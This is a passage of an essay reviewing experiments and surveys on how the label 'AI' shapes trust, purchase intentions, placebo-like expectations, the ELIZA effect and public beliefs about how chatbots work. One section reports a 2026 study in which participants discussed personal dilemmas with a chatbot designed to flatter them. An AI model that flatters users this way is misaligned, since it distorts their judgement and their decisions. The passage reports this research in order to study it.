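Cicek and colleagues reported in 2024 that the label can also put customers off. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a television that were identical except that one mentioned artificial intelligence. The group that saw the mention was less willing to buy the television. The researchers attributed the effect to lower emotional trust and found it was stronger for products that people consider risky. Although they measured only intentions to buy, the result suggests that AI washing may work better on investors than on shoppers.

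A word could make a product sound capable and also make people less willing to buy it, because people can believe that a system is powerful without believing that it is safe or suitable for the job. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), which reviews earlier research, lists expected effectiveness and trust as separate influences on whether people use an algorithm. People sometimes reject an algorithm that does better than a person (algorithm aversion), but in other settings they follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm (algorithm appreciation).

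A calculation with invented numbers shows how these influences can have opposite effects. Suppose a buyer thinks an ordinary device has a 90% chance of working and would be worth £100 to them if it did. They think the AI version would be worth £120 if it worked, but has only a 75% chance of working. If failure would cost nothing, both are worth £90 on average. If failure would cost £200, the ordinary device is worth £70 and the AI version £40. In that second case, the word "AI" makes the buyer less likely to pay for the device, even though it raises their opinion of what the device can do.

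The scores for "artificial intelligence" fit this account. People rated it as competent in general but trusted it least to judge an employee, where a mistake could harm someone. They trusted it much more to choose which component Chris should check.

### Comparisons with a human author

Several newer experiments test the label, but most compare AI with a person. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a nationally representative sample of UK adults. An AI label made people think a text was less accurate and made them less interested in the policy it described. It had no detectable effect on their support for the policy or their concern about online misinformation.

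In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), researchers took health information from people and from a language model, and labelled each kind as human in some cases and as AI in others, which separated the label from the actual author.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a person** | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| **Written by a language model** | 3.92 | 3.78 |

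The AI label lowered readers' average trust by 0.13 points. Text written by a language model scored 0.23 points higher than text written by people, whatever the label. Readers therefore trusted model-written text most when it was labelled as a person's.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a cooperation game in groups where researchers had labelled one teammate as either a human or an AI. Ratings of the group's fairness and trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the two labels. The only difference was that people with an "AI" teammate felt slightly less need to do what the group expected. But players received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, so they had little reason to think about any one teammate.

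These results can't settle the argument over the name, because readers who trust a text less when they learn that a machine wrote it might react the same way to "written by a computer program". Someone who wants to replace "AI" with another term needs a comparison between names for the same machine, as in the story about Chris. When the system evaluated Chris's work, changing "artificial intelligence" to "computer program" recovered less than a tenth of the trust that people lost when a machine replaced the manager. In the factory, the same change recovered about three-quarters of the lost trust, but people had lost less than half a point there.

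### Expecting help from an AI that does nothing

A placebo, such as a sugar pill, has no active ingredient but can make patients feel better because they expect it to. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) looked for a similar effect in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. They asked participants to unscramble words and told them that an AI would estimate their stress from a webcam picture and adjust the difficulty of the puzzles to suit them, but there was no AI and nothing adjusted the puzzles.

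In the main experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI, which actually did nothing, and 40 without it. They expected to solve 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without, but solved about 24 in each case. After each round, they still rated their performance higher if they thought the AI had helped.

People who expected the most from the AI tended to do better with it than without it. The researchers did not control how much each person expected, so this doesn't show that high expectations improved performance.

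An earlier experiment by the same team makes it harder to attribute raised expectations to the word itself. It divided 255 people into groups. One group heard the story about a neural network reading faces through a webcam, and another heard that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. This simpler story was at least as persuasive. It clearly raised expectations compared with no help, while the webcam story did not reliably do so.

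Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, gave 64 people a task in which a letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second and they had to say which of two letters it was. There was again no AI, but one group read that an AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. The other group read that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was unreliable and risky.

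Even the people who had read the warning thought they would do better with the AI. Participants' estimates of their score, averaged from before and after the task, were about 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it. They did respond slightly faster when they thought it was on (604 milliseconds instead of 611), and slightly more accurately (90.1% instead of 89.4%). For comparison, practice between the first and second halves of the session made them 23 milliseconds faster.

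It is doubtful that expectation caused even these small gains. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the size of the gain did not depend on whether they had. Some may also have skimmed the warning. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description, and half of them had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, though they still expected to be faster and to do better overall.

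Both teams compared having help from an AI with having no help. Neither tested the same imaginary assistant under the name "adaptive program", so the optimism they found may be about getting help from any kind of computer. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about user reviews, even sincere ones, because people can be satisfied with an AI product that makes no difference.

### A chatbot with a motive

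Those experiments gave people no system to judge, whereas Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab gave people a working chatbot and changed only what they believed about it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), 160 people talked to a mental health chatbot based on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that the chatbot had caring motives, some that it had manipulative motives, and some that it had no motives. Another 150 people did the same with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. Everyone rated their chatbot from 1 to 7.

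| What people heard about the chatbot | GPT-3: trustworthy | GPT-3: empathetic | ELIZA: trustworthy | ELIZA: empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has caring motives | 5.13 | 5.24 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 4.15 | 1.88 | 1.49 |
| It has manipulative motives | 3.81 | 3.88 | 2.02 | 1.62 |

With GPT-3, a one-sentence introduction changed the average trustworthiness rating by 1.3 points and the average empathy rating by 1.4. It also raised ratings of the mental health advice, although the same model gave the advice. With ELIZA, the introduction made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

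Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that only 24% of people told that the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative saw it as malicious, while most of those told that it was caring agreed. Among the few who saw it as manipulative, the tone of both sides' messages grew more negative as the conversation went on. The model continues whatever text it receives, so a suspicious user may draw colder replies from it and then feel that the suspicion was right. With so few people, the evidence for this is only suggestive.

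Every group knew it was talking to an AI, so the experiment measured the effect of a description rather than of the term "AI". The experiment matters to the argument because companies rarely use that term alone. They also call their products assistants, companions or colleagues, words that describe a motive or a role.

### The ELIZA effect

The label "AI" is one explanation for why people credit machines with minds, and ELIZA is the source of its main rival. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the program in the mid-1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by finding key words in a sentence and turning them into a question. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it might ask how long they had been unhappy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the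 room so that she could talk to it in private.

The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to attribute understanding to a program because it talks like someone who understands. Weizenbaum presented ELIZA as a computer program, and his secretary knew what it was. If conversation alone can lead people to believe a program understands them, dropping the name "AI" would do little to prevent it.

The ratings of GPT-3 and ELIZA support this explanation. Among people told that the chatbot had no motives, GPT-3 scored 2.7 points higher than ELIZA for trustworthiness, about twice the effect of the introduction. The comparison is a little rough because the two chatbots had separate groups of users in separate experiments, but the gap is very large. ELIZA no longer produces much of an ELIZA effect, apparently because people have become harder to impress since the 1960s. Users in 2023 gave it about 1.5 out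 of 7 for empathy and agreed strongly that it often made no sense.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a larger experiment, which also found that a notice saying only that the chatbot was an AI had very little effect once people were in conversation. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot designed to flatter them. They saw either no notice, a notice that it was an AI, a notice that it tended to agree with users, or a stronger warning about the effects of that tendency.

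The plain AI notice changed none of the measured perceptions. Any effect was smaller than 0.08 standard deviations, roughly half the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would interest them. The more specific warnings made people think the chatbot less objective, but they didn't make people feel less understood and had little effect on how far people took its advice. Many of the people without a notice had probably guessed they were talking to an AI, which would explain why telling the others made no difference.

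The label can still do harm. Langer's participants had only a name to go on, and it changed their answers. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for an hour has much better evidence, though the experience may mislead them in other ways. The name probably has the most influence on people who have to judge a system they haven't used, such as an official reading a tender or a patient reading a consent form. Researchers could test this directly by giving people either a fluent or a clumsy chatbot and calling it either "an AI" or "a text-prediction program".

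### How people think chatbots produce answers

In a 2025 survey, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what happens when they put a question to a chatbot. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports the results.

| Belief about how the chatbot answers | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It predicts which words should come next from patterns it has learned | 28% |
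| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Only 28% chose prediction, slightly more than the 25% expected from random guessing. Regular users did no better, at 27%. The second answer fairly describes how developers train a language model, though it leaves out the methods the model learns, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line. The first answer also has some basis, since many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, but they still compose the reply rather than copy it from a store of exact answers.

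These mistakes include underestimating AI as well as overestimating it. The fifth of people who think a chatbot follows a script hold the most literal version of the claim that a system does only what its designers programmed, and they underestimate what training can produce. People who think it looks up answers in a database also underestimate it, because they don't expect it to write anything new. But they probably trust it too much, since they would expect an answer to be either correct or missing and would be unprepared for a fluent answer that the chatbot had made up.

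Other people make the opposite mistake. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. People who used it more often attributed more experience to it, which is consistent with the ELIZA effect, but people inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT may also enjoy using it more.

*Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), a survey of American adults, found that 49% of language model users thought the models were smarter than themselves. This is harder to count as a mistake, because a model can know more law, chemistry and Portuguese than its user and still fail at things the user finds easy, and respondents were not asked what they meant by "smarter".

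Tully, Longoni and Appel found in 2025 that people who knew less about AI were generally more receptive to using it. This was because they were more likely to find it magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities, not because they thought it more capable. An explanation can take away the magic, so sceptics who insist that AI is "only" machine learning may be right about the phrase's effect on people. But a person who stops feeling awe has not necessarily learned what the system can do, and may go on to underestimate it.

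Asking every respondent the same question can't show that the name "AI" caused a belief. People may have learned about databases from search engines, about scripts from customer service chatbots and about conscious machines from films. Pollsters could better test the name's effect by asking half of their respondents about "AI" and the other half about "text-prediction software".

### What Americans mean by AI

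In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, such as *The Terminator*, while 7% named images and videos and 3% named search engines.

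This weakens the argument that the word mainly makes people think of science fiction. Science fiction may still be a secondary association, because the question recorded only the first thing people named. But far more Americans now connect the word with a product that about half of them use. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) puts the share who use chatbots at 49%, up from 33% two years earlier. According to Gizmodo, 42% use them to search for information, which may help explain why so many people imagine a database.

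People also disagree about how much of their daily life involves AI. In a 2024 Pew study, 79% of AI experts thought that Americans interacted with AI at least several times a day, while only 27% of the public thought that they did so themselves. By 2026 the public figure had risen to 36%. Most experts would count a spam filter or a map that predicts traffic as AI, but someone who thinks of AI as chatbots would not. For these products, the word leads people to overlook the AI, whereas critics fear that it leads them to overestimate it.

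Experts and the public also differed over how AI will affect the country. In the 2024 study, 56% of the experts expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. In this year's survey, 16% of adults expected a positive effect on society and 40% a negative one. People can know exactly how a chatbot works and still fear for their jobs, and many of the experts earn their living from the technology, so the public's view should not be treated as a misunderstanding that better terminology could correct.

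If "AI" now means a chatbot to many people, calling a narrow product "AI" may create a new kind of false expectation. Patients who hear that "an AI" will examine their retina might think it can also answer questions about their diet. An experiment could test this by describing the same retinal scanner to patients as "an AI" or as "image-analysis software", and asking what else they think it can do.
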